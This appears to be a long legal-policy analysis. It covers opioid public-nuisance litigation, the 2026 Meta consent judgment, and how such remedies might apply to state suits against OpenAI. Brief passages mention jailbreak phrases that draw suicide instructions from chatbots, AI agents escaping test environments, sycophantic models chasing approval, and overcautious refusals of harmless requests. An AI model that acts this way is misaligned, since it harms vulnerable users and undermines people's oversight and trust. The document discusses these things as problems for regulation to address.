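After tobacco, the states' largest campaign was against the companies that made and sold prescription opioids, which are strong, addictive painkillers. The opioid settlements avoided one of the tobacco agreement's failures by requiring states and local governments to spend most of the money on the epidemic. They also changed how some of the companies operate day to day, which the tobacco agreement barely attempted. Many of the suits relied on public nuisance, a claim that Florida and California now bring against OpenAI.

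### From blocked roads to painkillers

Most judges define a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. The definition comes from the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. In twelfth-century England, the king used public nuisance claims against people who blocked public roads and rivers. The claims later covered malarial ponds, diseased animals and fireworks in the street, and Oklahoma judges once applied the doctrine to a house with forty cats.

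The usual remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance. If a landowner's rubbish blocks a road, a judge orders the landowner to clear it. Damages, by contrast, compensate someone for harm already done. The distinction is less clear in an addiction epidemic, because people stay addicted after a company stops selling the drug. Governments therefore asked the opioid companies to pay for treatment and called the payment abatement.

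### Oklahoma's $465 million judgment

Oklahoma sued three groups of opioid manufacturers in 2017. Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. The state then dropped every claim against Johnson & Johnson except public nuisance and went to trial. After 33 days of hearings, the judge found that the company's marketing had been misleading and dangerous. He ordered it to pay $465 million to fund 21 government programmes for a year, with half the money going to addiction treatment. Oklahoma wanted 20 years of funding, or about $9.3 billion.

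In *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma reversed the judgment. The majority said that a public right concerns something everyone shares, such as clean water or an open road, and that injuries to many separate patients do not add up to one. They also said that a manufacturer cannot control its drug after selling it, and that nuisance law would leave it liable forever because no time limit applies. They asked whether sugar companies would be liable for obesity if opioids were a nuisance.

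The justices also rejected the remedy. Johnson & Johnson had stopped promoting opioids years earlier, so there was no conduct left to halt, and paying for the programmes would not end addiction. The size of the award was hard to defend in any case. The company had sold only 3% of the state's prescription opioids, but the trial judge held it liable for harm from all of them and did not deduct the other companies' settlements.

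Oklahoma took a large risk by keeping only one claim. The trial judge's findings about misleading marketing might have supported a deception claim, but the state no longer had one.

### Why the courts disagree

Other appeals courts have since reached different results.

| Court | Year | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Supreme Court | 2024 | Pharmacy chains | A state statute abolishes nuisance claims over the sale of products |
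| Maine Supreme Judicial Court | 2025 | Opioid marketers and distributors | Hospitals could not sue, because their injuries were not distinct enough from the public's |
| Fourth Circuit, applying West Virginia law | 2025 | Drug distributors | Distributing opioids can be a public nuisance |
| Maryland Supreme Court | 2026 | Pharmacies and companies that manage drug benefits | Licensed dispensing of opioids is not a public nuisance |

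The Ohio case was about the wording of a statute. In 2002 the state's justices had let Cincinnati bring a nuisance claim against gun makers, and the legislature responded by adding "any public nuisance claim" over a product's sale or marketing to the claims that a state law abolished. Deters (2024), in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, held that this covered claims for abatement as well as damages. The ruling removed the basis for a $650 million award that two counties had won against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, as ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies* reports. Two justices dissented in part. They noted that Ohio counties had used earlier opioid money for treatment centres, drug courts and naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and argued that this was abatement in any ordinary sense.

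In *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland*, Booth (2026) rejected the companies' argument that a nuisance must involve land, but found no common public right at stake. She added that she would not have extended the law anyway, because state and federal rules already govern almost every step of prescribing and dispensing opioids. Some of her colleagues thought the majority went too far and reasoned inconsistently, according to Conduit Street's *Deep Dive* (2026). The next month the court threw out Baltimore's trial victory over two distributors (Insurance Journal, *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict*, 2026). Andre Davis, a former federal judge and former chief lawyer for Baltimore, told The Daily Record (2026) that nuisance claims might still succeed in other kinds of case.

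The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the opposite view in a suit by the city of Huntington and the surrounding county, where more than a tenth of the nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted to opioids. Keenan (2025), in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, treated public health as a public right. She reasoned that product-liability law compensates individual users, while nuisance law can also help people who never used the product but live with its effects. She also held that abatement can go beyond ordering a company to stop. The local governments wanted $2.5 billion over 15 years, or about $17,000 per resident. Keenan did not award the money but sent the case back to the trial judge, who had misread the distributors' legal duties and ruled in their favor.

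The distributors' legal duties help explain the disagreement. Federal law required them to look for suspicious orders and report them. Under West Virginia law, breaking a statute is one way to show that conduct was unreasonable. If the conduct was lawful, the judge must weigh its usefulness against the harm, and the government's case is much harder to win when the product is a medicine that many patients need. Nuisance law seems most defensible when a company ignored a specific duty to protect the public, and least defensible when the complaint is only that it sold something dangerous.

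### How the distributors set their own limits

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen distribute about 90% of the country's prescription opioids. Each set a limit, or threshold, on how much it would supply to each pharmacy in a month without a further check. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did not specify a formula. AmerisourceBergen set its thresholds at three times a pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months.

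A limit based on past orders can rise with the problem it is meant to catch. Suppose a pharmacy orders 10,000 pills a month and its limit is three times that, or 30,000. If it orders 30,000 a month for the next four months, its limit rises to 90,000. If it then orders 90,000 a month for four months, its limit rises to 270,000 without the pharmacy exceeding its limit at any point.

In practice, the companies often raised the limits. Keenan describes an email in which an AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so that the pharmacies could ask for an increase before the company had to report their orders. Some McKesson staff called that company's limit increases "almost automatic". The companies also rarely reported orders that went over the limit. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 such orders from one local pharmacy and reported 16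 of them to the DEA.

The distributors had large compliance teams and had shown their monitoring systems to the DEA, which did not object. Their case is a reason to be wary of letting an AI company design its own safety tests, because the company could run every test it promised and still change the passing score whenever a model came close to failing.

### What the distributors agreed to change

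In February 2022 the three distributors completed a settlement with most states, worth up to $21 billion over 18 years. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion in a parallel deal and stop selling opioids. At least 85% of the money must go towards treating and preventing addiction and dealing with its effects. Judges in the participating states entered the terms as consent judgments, and the rules on the distributors' operations last ten years.

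The rules still require the distributor to set a threshold for each pharmacy's orders, but its compliance staff must decide the level without input from sales staff. The distributor may not tell the pharmacy its threshold, which makes it harder for the pharmacy to keep its orders just below it. The distributor must block suspicious orders and report them to regulators. It must also watch for warning signs in the pharmacy's business, such as many customers who pay cash or travel long distances, and stop supplying a pharmacy that shows enough of them.

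These checks would still miss a pharmacy that divides its orders. Suppose a pharmacy's patients need about 10,000 pills a month, and each of the three distributors has set its threshold at 12,000. If the pharmacy orders 9,000 from each, it receives 27,000 pills, nearly three times what its patients need, but no distributor sees an unusual order. The settlement therefore requires the companies to pay for an independent clearinghouse that combines their data. The clearinghouse shows the distributors and state regulators how much each pharmacy is getting in total, without any distributor handing its sales records to a competitor.

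For the first five years, an independent monitor reviews samples of the distributors' decisions, including those on threshold increases and new customers, and reports to the states. This is much better than asking whether a company has written procedures, since the distributors had them when they were raising limits almost automatically.

Other opioid settlements added a public archive of internal documents. The University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University run the archive, which is modelled on the tobacco one. The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised opioid makers on sales, agreed in 2021 to publish its records. The archive also holds more than a million documents from the manufacturer Mallinckrodt.

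### Did the terms work?

The distributors' new rules are hard to credit with saving lives. American doctors were already writing about half as many opioid prescriptions per person in 2022 as in 2012. By then most opioid deaths involved illegally made fentanyl, which the distributors do not ship. Overdose deaths fell sharply in 2024, but changes in the fentanyl supply, wider use of naloxone and better treatment are all more likely causes than monthly thresholds for pharmacies.

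The clearest reported effect is a shortage of some controlled drugs at pharmacies. The New York Times reported in 2023 that distributors had cut off pharmacists' orders for several of them, including the anxiety drug Xanax and the attention-deficit drug Adderall. Because the thresholds were secret, pharmacists often could not find out how close they were to the limit or plan around it. Some patients with valid prescriptions went without their medicine.

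A distributor risks contempt if it ships a suspicious order, but usually faces no penalty for blocking a legitimate one. An AI company under a similar court order would have the same incentive to refuse too much. A court order that requires ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests should therefore also require measuring how often it refuses harmless ones, and the monitor should report both refusal rates.

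### Thousands of other plaintiffs

The states did not control the opioid litigation. More than 3,000 counties, cities, tribes and others brought their own suits, partly because many local officials had watched state legislatures spend the tobacco settlement money on other things. Dan Polster, a federal judge in Ohio, oversaw most of these cases. He tried to let about 34,000 local governments bargain as one group, but in 2020 an appeals court held that the rules on class actions did not allow it.

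The distributors had little reason to pay the states billions of dollars if every county could go on suing, so the settlement made roughly half of each state's possible payment depend on its counties and cities joining. This gave the governor, the attorney general and every county that had joined a strong reason to persuade the others. A state could also earn the extra money by passing a law that barred local opioid suits. Nearly all the local governments that had sued in the participating states eventually joined.

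This produced a national settlement faster than thousands of trials would have, though it put heavy pressure on communities that wanted a trial. Refusing to join was risky. Baltimore turned down the national deal with the distributors, won at trial, and then lost its verdict in Maryland's highest court. Huntington lost at trial, and its appeal took three more years.

The 2019 bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, showed how hard it is to bind plaintiffs who reject a settlement. The company's owners, members of the Sackler family, later offered up to $6 billion on condition that nobody could sue them over opioids, including people who had rejected the deal. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that bankruptcy law does not allow a judge to impose such a release. The ruling delayed payments to victims, but the states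 then negotiated a larger plan, worth about $7.4 billion, with most of the money coming from the Sacklers. A judge approved it in November 2025. People who do not consent to the new plan can still sue the family.

OpenAI would face the same difficulty in a settlement with the states. An attorney general can give up the state's claims but not those of a family whose child has died, so OpenAI could settle with every state and still face the private suits in California. Counties and school districts could also sue over what they spend on counselling. If many did, the states would probably need the same kind of incentive to bring them into one deal.

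### What abating a chatbot would mean

The Florida Attorney General asks the court to declare OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance. The nuisance count defines the term broadly, as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, and relies on the same conduct as the complaint's other nine counts. It requests money and an injunction "to abate the public nuisance", but does not specify what OpenAI would have to do or what the money would pay for.

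Florida's precedents are not encouraging. In 2001 a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers seeking an order that they redesign their products. The judges saw the suit as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts. California's judges are more receptive. In 2017 they upheld an order that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because the companies had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. A New Mexico court's abatement order against Meta shows that a judge may apply nuisance law to an online service.

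The Oklahoma justices' point about control is much weaker against OpenAI than against a drug company. Johnson & Johnson could not change a pill after a patient had bought it. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change overnight how it replies to every user. A developer that lets people download a model is more like the drug company, because it cannot recall or repair their copies.

The requirement of a public right is a bigger obstacle. A teenager who receives instructions for self-harm suffers a serious private injury, but even many such injuries may not amount to a public one. Florida has a stronger argument about the shooting at Florida State University, because the victims were members of the public in a public place. OpenAI would reply that the gunman, not the chatbot, interfered with public safety. The opioid distributors made a similar argument about doctors who overprescribed,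 and Keenan did not accept that this freed them from liability as a matter of law.

If Florida wins, the simplest abatement order would require OpenAI to fix the features that cause the harm, such as a failure to stop when a user describes a plan for suicide. A complete ban on ChatGPT would be hard to justify. In the Maryland case, Booth cited an earlier ruling that an abatement order should go no further than necessary. The court in that earlier case refused to let a judge order a building demolished over drug dealing there. By the same reasoning, a judge should not close a service that millions use lawfully if better safeguards would remove the danger.

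Ordering OpenAI to pay money is harder to justify, because nobody knows how much of the damage ChatGPT caused. Suppose Florida spends $200 million a year on mental-health care for teenagers in crisis, and ChatGPT is responsible for 1% of the need. OpenAI's share would be $2 million, but a judge who followed the Oklahoma trial court would order it to pay the full $200 million. A court should require evidence of the company's share before ordering any payment, and current research on chatbots cannot provide that evidence.

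### A clearinghouse for AI incidents

The opioid clearinghouse works because pharmacies buy from several distributors. Chatbot users can switch between companies just as easily. If ChatGPT refuses to answer a teenager's question, the teenager can ask a competitor's chatbot, which has no record of the first conversation.

Copying the opioid system directly would still be a mistake. To connect the two conversations, the companies would have to identify the teenager and share what may be the teenager's most private writing. Unlike a pharmacy, which is a licensed business that expects regulators to inspect its orders, a chatbot user is a private person. People might stop asking for help if they knew that one company would tell others about a refusal.

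Pooling data makes more sense for reports of model failures. If users discover a phrase that gets one chatbot to give suicide instructions, the same phrase may work on others, and a shared report could let their developers fix the problem before anyone used the phrase on them. Reports could also cover agents that escape a test environment, since systems from OpenAI and at least one other company have misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Each report would describe what the model did and how the company stopped it, without names or transcripts.

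Attorneys general should be careful about using such reports to rank companies. AI companies have no agreed definition of an incident, whereas distributors all count pills. A company that searches carefully might report 80 failures while a more dangerous company that searches carelessly reports five. The clearinghouse would need common definitions and the number of conversations or tests behind each count.

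A similar reporting system for AI would also need most of the industry to take part. Three companies could supply nearly complete data on opioids, but ChatGPT has only about half of the American chatbot market, and a settlement with OpenAI cannot require Google or Meta to report anything. A state that settles with OpenAI first could still require it to report incidents to an independent body in a format that other companies can use. This would be useful even if no other company joined, because the states would no longer depend on OpenAI's choice of what to disclose. Later settlements could add other companies, though a statute would bring them in faster.

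## The social media cases and the Meta settlement

Attorneys general who want to change how ChatGPT treats teenagers have a recent model in the consent judgment that Meta accepted on August 26, 2026. Unlike the tobacco and opioid settlements, it mainly changes the product. The states won it in a case built largely on consumer-protection law. Unusually, about $5 billion of the settlement money and some of the strictest limits on teenagers' use depend on what Meta's competitors do.

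### New Mexico's two awards

In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California. Others, including Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont, sued in their own courts. Florida filed a separate complaint that became part of the federal litigation, according to a ruling published by FindLaw. The states alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them compulsively, had misled the public about the risks, and had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

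New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta separately that December, after investigators posing as children online received sexual material and messages from adults. His case was the first to reach a jury, which set a $375 million penalty. Five months later, in August 2026, the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to abate the harm to young people. The $942 million that Meta reportedly owes New Mexico combines the penalty for past conduct with the money to repair the damage.

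The awards come to roughly $440 for each of New Mexico's approximately 2.1 million residents. At that rate, California alone would have received about $17 billion, which is roughly the most that Meta will pay to all the states in the later settlement. New Mexico could still lose some of its money on appeal, but the other states accepted much less per resident in return for certainty.

MLex reports that the settling states also negotiated an independent auditor, which New Mexico failed to obtain in its court order. Although New Mexico won at trial, its Department of Justice has since asked state legislators for a law on age verification, "not just a court order", and for a complete overhaul of the state's consumer-protection laws. It wants a statute partly because the court order binds only Meta.

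### The trial in Oakland

The federal trial opened in Oakland on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks of social media, and two dozen states added claims under the federal children's privacy law, according to the Daily Journal. The court expected the trial to last through October.

Jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers and the states' expert on psychology. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, began his testimony late on August 25 and was due back the next morning. Instead, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers spent that morning questioning the lawyers about a settlement. She largely supported it, but worried that teenagers might find ways around the new parental controls. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that she had entered final judgment by mid-afternoon.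 That gave her very little time to consider terms that will govern how millions of teenagers use two of the country's largest social networks.

Meta's internal research was central to the states' case, as the cigarette companies' documents had been in the 1990s. The states began investigating in 2021. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice, they found that Meta had designed Instagram's features to addict children while recording the effects on their mental health.

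Some of this research was public long before the trial. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published an internal slide stating that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child-safety leader who testified in Oakland, had told the US Senate in 2023 about an Instagram survey in which roughly one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

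Neither survey proves that Instagram caused mental illness. A 2020 Meta experiment called Project Mercury came closer. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings that became public in November 2025. Meta said the study was flawed because participants' expectations had influenced the results. That is a reasonable scientific objection, since people who have read that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But it is a weaker defence against a deception claim, which depends on whether Meta told parents less than it knew.

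Because Meta settled, the Oakland jury did not decide whether Instagram's design was unfair, whether Meta had deceived anyone, or whether it had broken the children's privacy law. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that the settlement spared its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from cross-examination. Massachusetts and Vermont, whose highest courts had allowed their suits to continue, also settled, so those rulings remain but no trial will test the facts behind them. The settlement also stopped a separate trial in Tennessee, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*.

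An attorney general suing OpenAI can therefore cite the Meta judgment as evidence that such limits are feasible, but not as a ruling that the law requires them.

### What changes for teenagers

The judgment limits teenagers to two hours a day on Meta's apps, blocks their access at night, and requires Meta to mute notifications during school hours. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) confirms that teenagers cannot turn off the daily limit and that the night block applies by default. None of these terms depends on what a teenager is reading or watching, which should help them survive a free-speech challenge.

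Other terms concern what teenagers see. Meta must hide the number of likes and reactions by default and remove certain filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also show "productive pause" prompts to discourage long sessions, and let teenagers choose a chronological feed with no algorithmic personalisation (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

Under the settlement, like counts are hidden from teenagers unless they turn them back on, but the personalised feed stays unless they switch to a chronological one. Most people leave default settings alone, so the chronological feed will probably reach far fewer teenagers than the hidden like counts will. This difference is important because the personalised feed is probably the feature that does most to hold users' attention.

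None of these limits will work if a 14-year-old can pass as an adult. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, with error rates below set thresholds.

Meta obtained some legal protection in exchange. To discover that a user is 11, its software may have to analyse the child's data before a parent has consented, which could break the privacy laws the states were enforcing. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* explains that the attorneys general gave up specified claims over the data Meta needs to determine age, and that Meta's promise to build the system depends on that concession. Meta may generally keep the data only long enough to determine the user's age. An AI company that had to detect children from their conversations would want the same protection, and states could reasonably grant it on similar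 conditions.

### Why some reports say $17.1 billion and others $18 billion

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) lists 51 jurisdictions in the settlement: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on the list. Meta counts 52, probably because it includes Texas, which announced its own agreement the same day.

| Part of the payment | Amount | When Meta owes it |
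|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payments to the 51 jurisdictions | $12.1 billion | In annual instalments, once each jurisdiction's judgment is in place |
| Contingent payments to the 51 jurisdictions | About $5 billion | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties |
| Separate settlement with Texas | Over $1 billion | Under Texas's own agreement |

The first two rows total $17.1 billion. Adding Texas brings the sum to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Some news reports used the larger figure without explaining that it combined two agreements. For example, Lopez's *Meta to give Texas over $1 billion in settlement* (2026) described a single $18 billion settlement. The Texas agreement has similar terms, including a two-hour daily limit and a night mode, according to Klibanoff's *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion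 in child safety case* (2026).

Meta puts the contingent part of the settlement at $5.3 billion, according to Gioino (2026) in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*. Subtracting the guaranteed payments from the $17.1 billion total gives a slightly lower figure of $5 billion. On either figure, nearly a third of the total may never be paid.

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* puts California's guaranteed share at $153.6 million a year and its maximum total at nearly $2.2 billion. Ten guaranteed payments would total $1.54 billion, and the remaining $660 million or so depends on Meta's competitors. The first instalment was due by September 26, 2026, and later ones are due each January. Gonzalez Rogers's judgment covered only the 27 states in the federal case, and the other states receive nothing until their own judgments are in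 place.

If Meta pays the guaranteed $12.1 billion over ten years, it will pay about $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The cost after tax may be lower. Companies normally cannot deduct what they pay a government over a violation of law, but they can deduct restitution and the cost of repairing harm. The states must tell the tax authorities that at least half the money is for these purposes. If Meta deducts half of the $12.1 billion at the federal rate of 21%, it will save about $1.3 billion.

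The judgment lists ways for states to spend the money, including crisis lines, after-school programmes and youth mental health, but states do not have to follow the list. The opioid settlements restricted how states could spend the proceeds, so it's disappointing that the attorneys general did not insist on a similar rule here.

### What the auditor can do

A State Committee and an independent auditor will supervise Meta. The committee will include at most six attorney general offices, from both political parties. The committee and Meta must both approve the auditor, who can question staff, examine Meta's systems, and obtain raw data, internal documents and communications. The auditor can report concerns directly to the committee.

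This is much better access than an outside researcher gets. But the auditor has little power to make Meta act on what it learns. Suppose the auditor discovers that a third of 15-year-olds avoid the daily limit by opening a second account with a false birth date. If it considers this a material weakness, Meta must write a corrective plan. The auditor can recommend a remedy, such as linking accounts that share a phone, but its recommendations are not binding, so Meta can choose another. If the states think the chosen remedy is too weak, they must persuade a judge that Meta has broken the judgment.

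This arrangement has a sensible rationale, since an auditor who could order design changes would be running part of the company without being accountable to its owners or to voters. But it still gives Meta considerable room to delay, because the company can try one modest remedy after another while the auditor measures each.

The auditor's reports are confidential, and the public receives only summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, welcomed independent checks on Meta's statements but told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would be unable to judge the risks for themselves. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on how teenagers evade age checks could teach others to do it. That reason does not apply to basic results, such as the share of teenagers who exceed two hours a day.

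Béjar has a more basic objection. He wants "effectiveness obligations", under which someone other than Meta would measure the harm young people experience and Meta would have to reduce it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice says the auditor and the committee will regularly assess both whether Meta has introduced the features and how well they work, which partly answers his objection. But it is easier to assess whether a night block reduces use at night than whether teenagers sleep better or feel less anxious, and Meta could meet every specific duty without teenagers' health improving.

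The judgment also bans deceptive claims about safety, but it places special limits on how states can enforce that ban. This leniency is strange because attorneys general have their strongest legal case against false statements about safety, and a company that has just accepted new safeguards has a strong incentive to overstate them in its advertising.

Meta's obligations last for ten years, but the auditor serves for only the first five, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. After that, the states will no longer have the person best placed to notice a breach and will have to rely on complaints, whistleblowers and their own investigators. Meta's apps may also look very different by then.

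### When competitors join

Meta argues that a limit on one app only moves teenagers to another. For example, a girl who spends three hours a day on Instagram would lose one of them under the two-hour limit. If she then spent 48 more minutes on TikTok, her total time on social media would fall by only 12 minutes. Meta would lose a third of her time on Instagram, most of it to a competitor, with very little benefit to her.

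The judgment responds with a condition called "industry-wide adoption". If TikTok, YouTube and Snap all become bound by "substantively equivalent obligations", Meta must tighten the daily limit, extend the night block and make the contingent payments. A competitor can satisfy the condition in one of three ways:

- It can reach a similar settlement or make another binding commitment.
- It can become subject to a state or federal law that imposes equivalent duties.
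- It can comply voluntarily, if someone verifies that it has.

The condition also requires the competitors to take on payments comparable to Meta's, though ComplexDiscovery describes a separate monetary test for companies with annual profits above $10 billion. Google, which owns YouTube, earns far more than that, but Snap's annual profits have never been near that level.

This gives each state a strong reason to pursue Meta's competitors. California would gain about $660 million if all of them adopt the same rules, in addition to anything those companies pay the state directly. Keller (2026) calls the payment a "bounty" for imposing particular rules on other companies in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, and says she has found no precedent for it.

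The tobacco agreement was fairly similar, since states risked losing money if they did not pass its model law for companies outside the agreement, but legislators had to vote for that law. Under the Meta judgment, an attorney general can earn money for the state by negotiating a competitor's product design in private. A payment of this size could also affect whom the state sues. YouTube might reasonably wonder whether an attorney general was pursuing it because of the evidence or because of the $660 million.

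A defender of the clause could say that the states wanted industry-wide rules anyway, and that Meta is only paying them for work they would have done. This is plausible, since attorneys general were investigating or suing several of these companies before the settlement. The argument would be more convincing if the contingent money went to a fund that no attorney general's office or legislature controlled.

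The clause also makes teenagers wait for the tighter limit. If that limit is better for a 13-year-old on Instagram, it would do some good even before TikTok adopted it. The states presumably accepted the delay because Meta would not agree to the tighter limit alone, but the clause in effect lets YouTube decide how long a child may use Instagram.

The second route, legislation, may be less useful than it looks. AEI notes a criticism that the government "could never legislate" some of the terms because of the First Amendment. If so, a competitor could challenge a law that copied the judgment, and the condition would have to be met through settlements or voluntary compliance.

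### Keeping the terms equal

Two further clauses stop the deal from coming to favour one side. The first protects the states by requiring Meta to offer any stricter terms it accepts from one state to all the others within 30 days. No state therefore had to fear looking foolish for settling early.

The second protects Meta. If a settling state later gives a competitor more favourable terms for comparable claims, it must offer Meta the same terms. For example, if Ohio settled with YouTube for a three-hour daily limit, Meta could ask Ohio for three hours as well.

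This discourages a state from offering a competitor more favourable terms, which may be good when the competitor is rich and the concession is unjustified, but is less so when the competitor's product is different. Teenagers use YouTube for school lessons as well as entertainment, so a longer time limit might be sensible there, but Ohio would risk weakening the limit on Instagram if it granted one. A state can avoid this only by showing that the claims are not comparable or that the terms are not really more favourable.

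The clause that protects the states would be worth copying in an AI settlement, but the one that protects the company would be more dangerous there, because chatbots differ from one another even more than social networks do. A state that had settled with OpenAI would have to think about ChatGPT whenever it negotiated with a small company that makes a tutoring program.

### TikTok's deal with Alabama

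The clauses had their first test in September 2026, when Alabama, which had settled with Meta, also settled with TikTok. Keller reports that TikTok made similar-looking changes to its product, described partly in the same words as Meta's judgment. TikTok agreed to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

Alabama can therefore more than double its money if other states accept TikTok's terms. Unlike Meta's clause, which pays states for binding Meta's competitors, TikTok's clause pays Alabama if other states settle with TikTok itself. This gives Alabama's attorney general a financial reason to recommend TikTok's offer to officials who should be judging it on its merits.

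Keller also finds differences between the two companies' safety terms. If TikTok's are easier to meet, Meta could argue that Alabama must relax the terms of Meta's judgment to match. The states could argue that TikTok has not accepted equivalent duties. If so, TikTok's settlement would not count towards industry-wide adoption, and Meta would not owe the extra money. The parties may have to ask a judge how similar the two sets of safety rules for teenagers must be.

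Texas had a case against TikTok scheduled for trial in the autumn, according to ComplexDiscovery. A verdict could make TikTok more or less willing to settle other cases. Bell (2026), in *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*, reports that the Meta deal could force all three companies to change their apps. At a minimum, the companies will find it harder to tell a jury that the limits Meta accepted are technically impossible.

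### What the critics want changed

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll, even though Massachusetts had made the endless feed one of its main complaints. The daily limit partly addresses this, since a teenager can't scroll for five hours if the app closes after two, and the pause prompts may break up long sessions. But infinite scroll can still make those two hours feel compulsive, and it will work as before on adults.

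Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, argues that the settlement relies too much on parents. She would rather Meta change the algorithms designed to keep children on its apps than expect families to police them. Her criticism is fair for the optional controls, which tend to help the children whose parents already pay attention, but less so for the daily limit and the night block, which apply even if a parent does nothing.

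Other critics think the settlement goes too far. Age checks may make it harder to use Facebook anonymously, and teenagers who never agreed to the deal will lose access to lawful speech after two hours. Meta's waiver of legal challenges does not cover their rights.

Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, draws the opposite lesson. She says that by asking a court to approve the design changes, Meta has admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. But the settlement doesn't show that Meta has admitted this, since companies often accept terms they believe a court could not have imposed.

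Florida refused to join the settlement. It could still win a larger award, as New Mexico did, but it could also lose, and until it wins or settles, it has no judgment to enforce for its teenagers. If the settlement's clause on stricter terms covers agreements with states outside the deal, the states that joined will also get any better terms Florida negotiates with Meta. Florida was also the first state to sue OpenAI, so a company hoping to settle every chatbot case at once should not assume that Florida will sign.

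Families and school districts can still pursue their own suits against Meta, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, predicts that the settlement will not stop them. Some of the evidence that the Oakland jury never heard may therefore come out in those trials.

### Chatbots and the new-competitor clause

The judgment also covers the possibility that a new app will draw teenagers away. An app counts as a new competitor if it works much like the existing social networks, has at least five million teenage users, and keeps users for at least 30 minutes a day for four months in a row. If such an app has not accepted equivalent duties, industry-wide adoption can lapse even after TikTok, YouTube and Snap have joined.

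Products whose main function is AI or a chatbot do not count toward the condition, so even ten million teenagers spending an hour a day talking to ChatGPT or Character.AI would not affect it. The exclusion prevents Meta from using the growth of chatbots as a reason to withhold money or loosen its limits. But it also means that states earn nothing from Meta for binding AI companies, and a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can move to a chatbot that has no limit.

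King thinks AI developers should still take notice, because they will not have the "5-7 years" that social media companies spent on their approach to children. The first suits against Meta took nearly three years to produce a settlement, and ChatGPT may go through many versions in that time.

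## What a settlement could require of an AI model

A settlement with an AI company would need terms for what a chatbot says to its users, which the tobacco and opioid agreements never had to cover. Attorneys general have already drawn up a list of 16 demands, which 42 of them sent in December 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The companies had until January 16, 2026 to commit to meeting them. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta documents that allowed the company's chatbots to flirt and act out romances with children as young as eight.

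### The demands of December 2025

The Attorneys General (2025) blamed part of the problem on training that rewards a model for replies people rate highly. They said sycophancy occurs when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". They also objected to "delusional" outputs, defined as any that are "either false or likely to mislead the user", including those that make the chatbot seem human. This definition covers ordinary factual errors, such as giving the wrong date for a battle.

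Under these demands, companies should test their models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs and publish the results before release. They should also let academics and civil society groups run their own pre-release tests and publish the findings without the company's approval. After release, companies should keep a warning permanently on the screen where people type, log incidents publicly, and notify users who may have received a harmful output. A company that cannot stem dangerous outputs should recall the product.

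Other demands are that the company keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, name the executives responsible for safety, and judge staff partly on safety results. For children's accounts, it should prevent unlawful outputs that encourage self-harm, drug use, violence or secrecy from parents. It should also publish a protocol on whether and when it will report worrying conversations to parents, mental health professionals or the police.

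A judge could put many of these demands into an order with little change, because it is easy to check whether a company has displayed a warning or named an executive. The demand for testing is much harder to enforce. The attorneys general want tests that "ensure" models do not produce potentially harmful outputs, and no developer can promise that. Under a literal reading, one harmful reply in a million would be a breach. The recall demand has a similar gap because it sets no threshold for the number of dangerous outputs.

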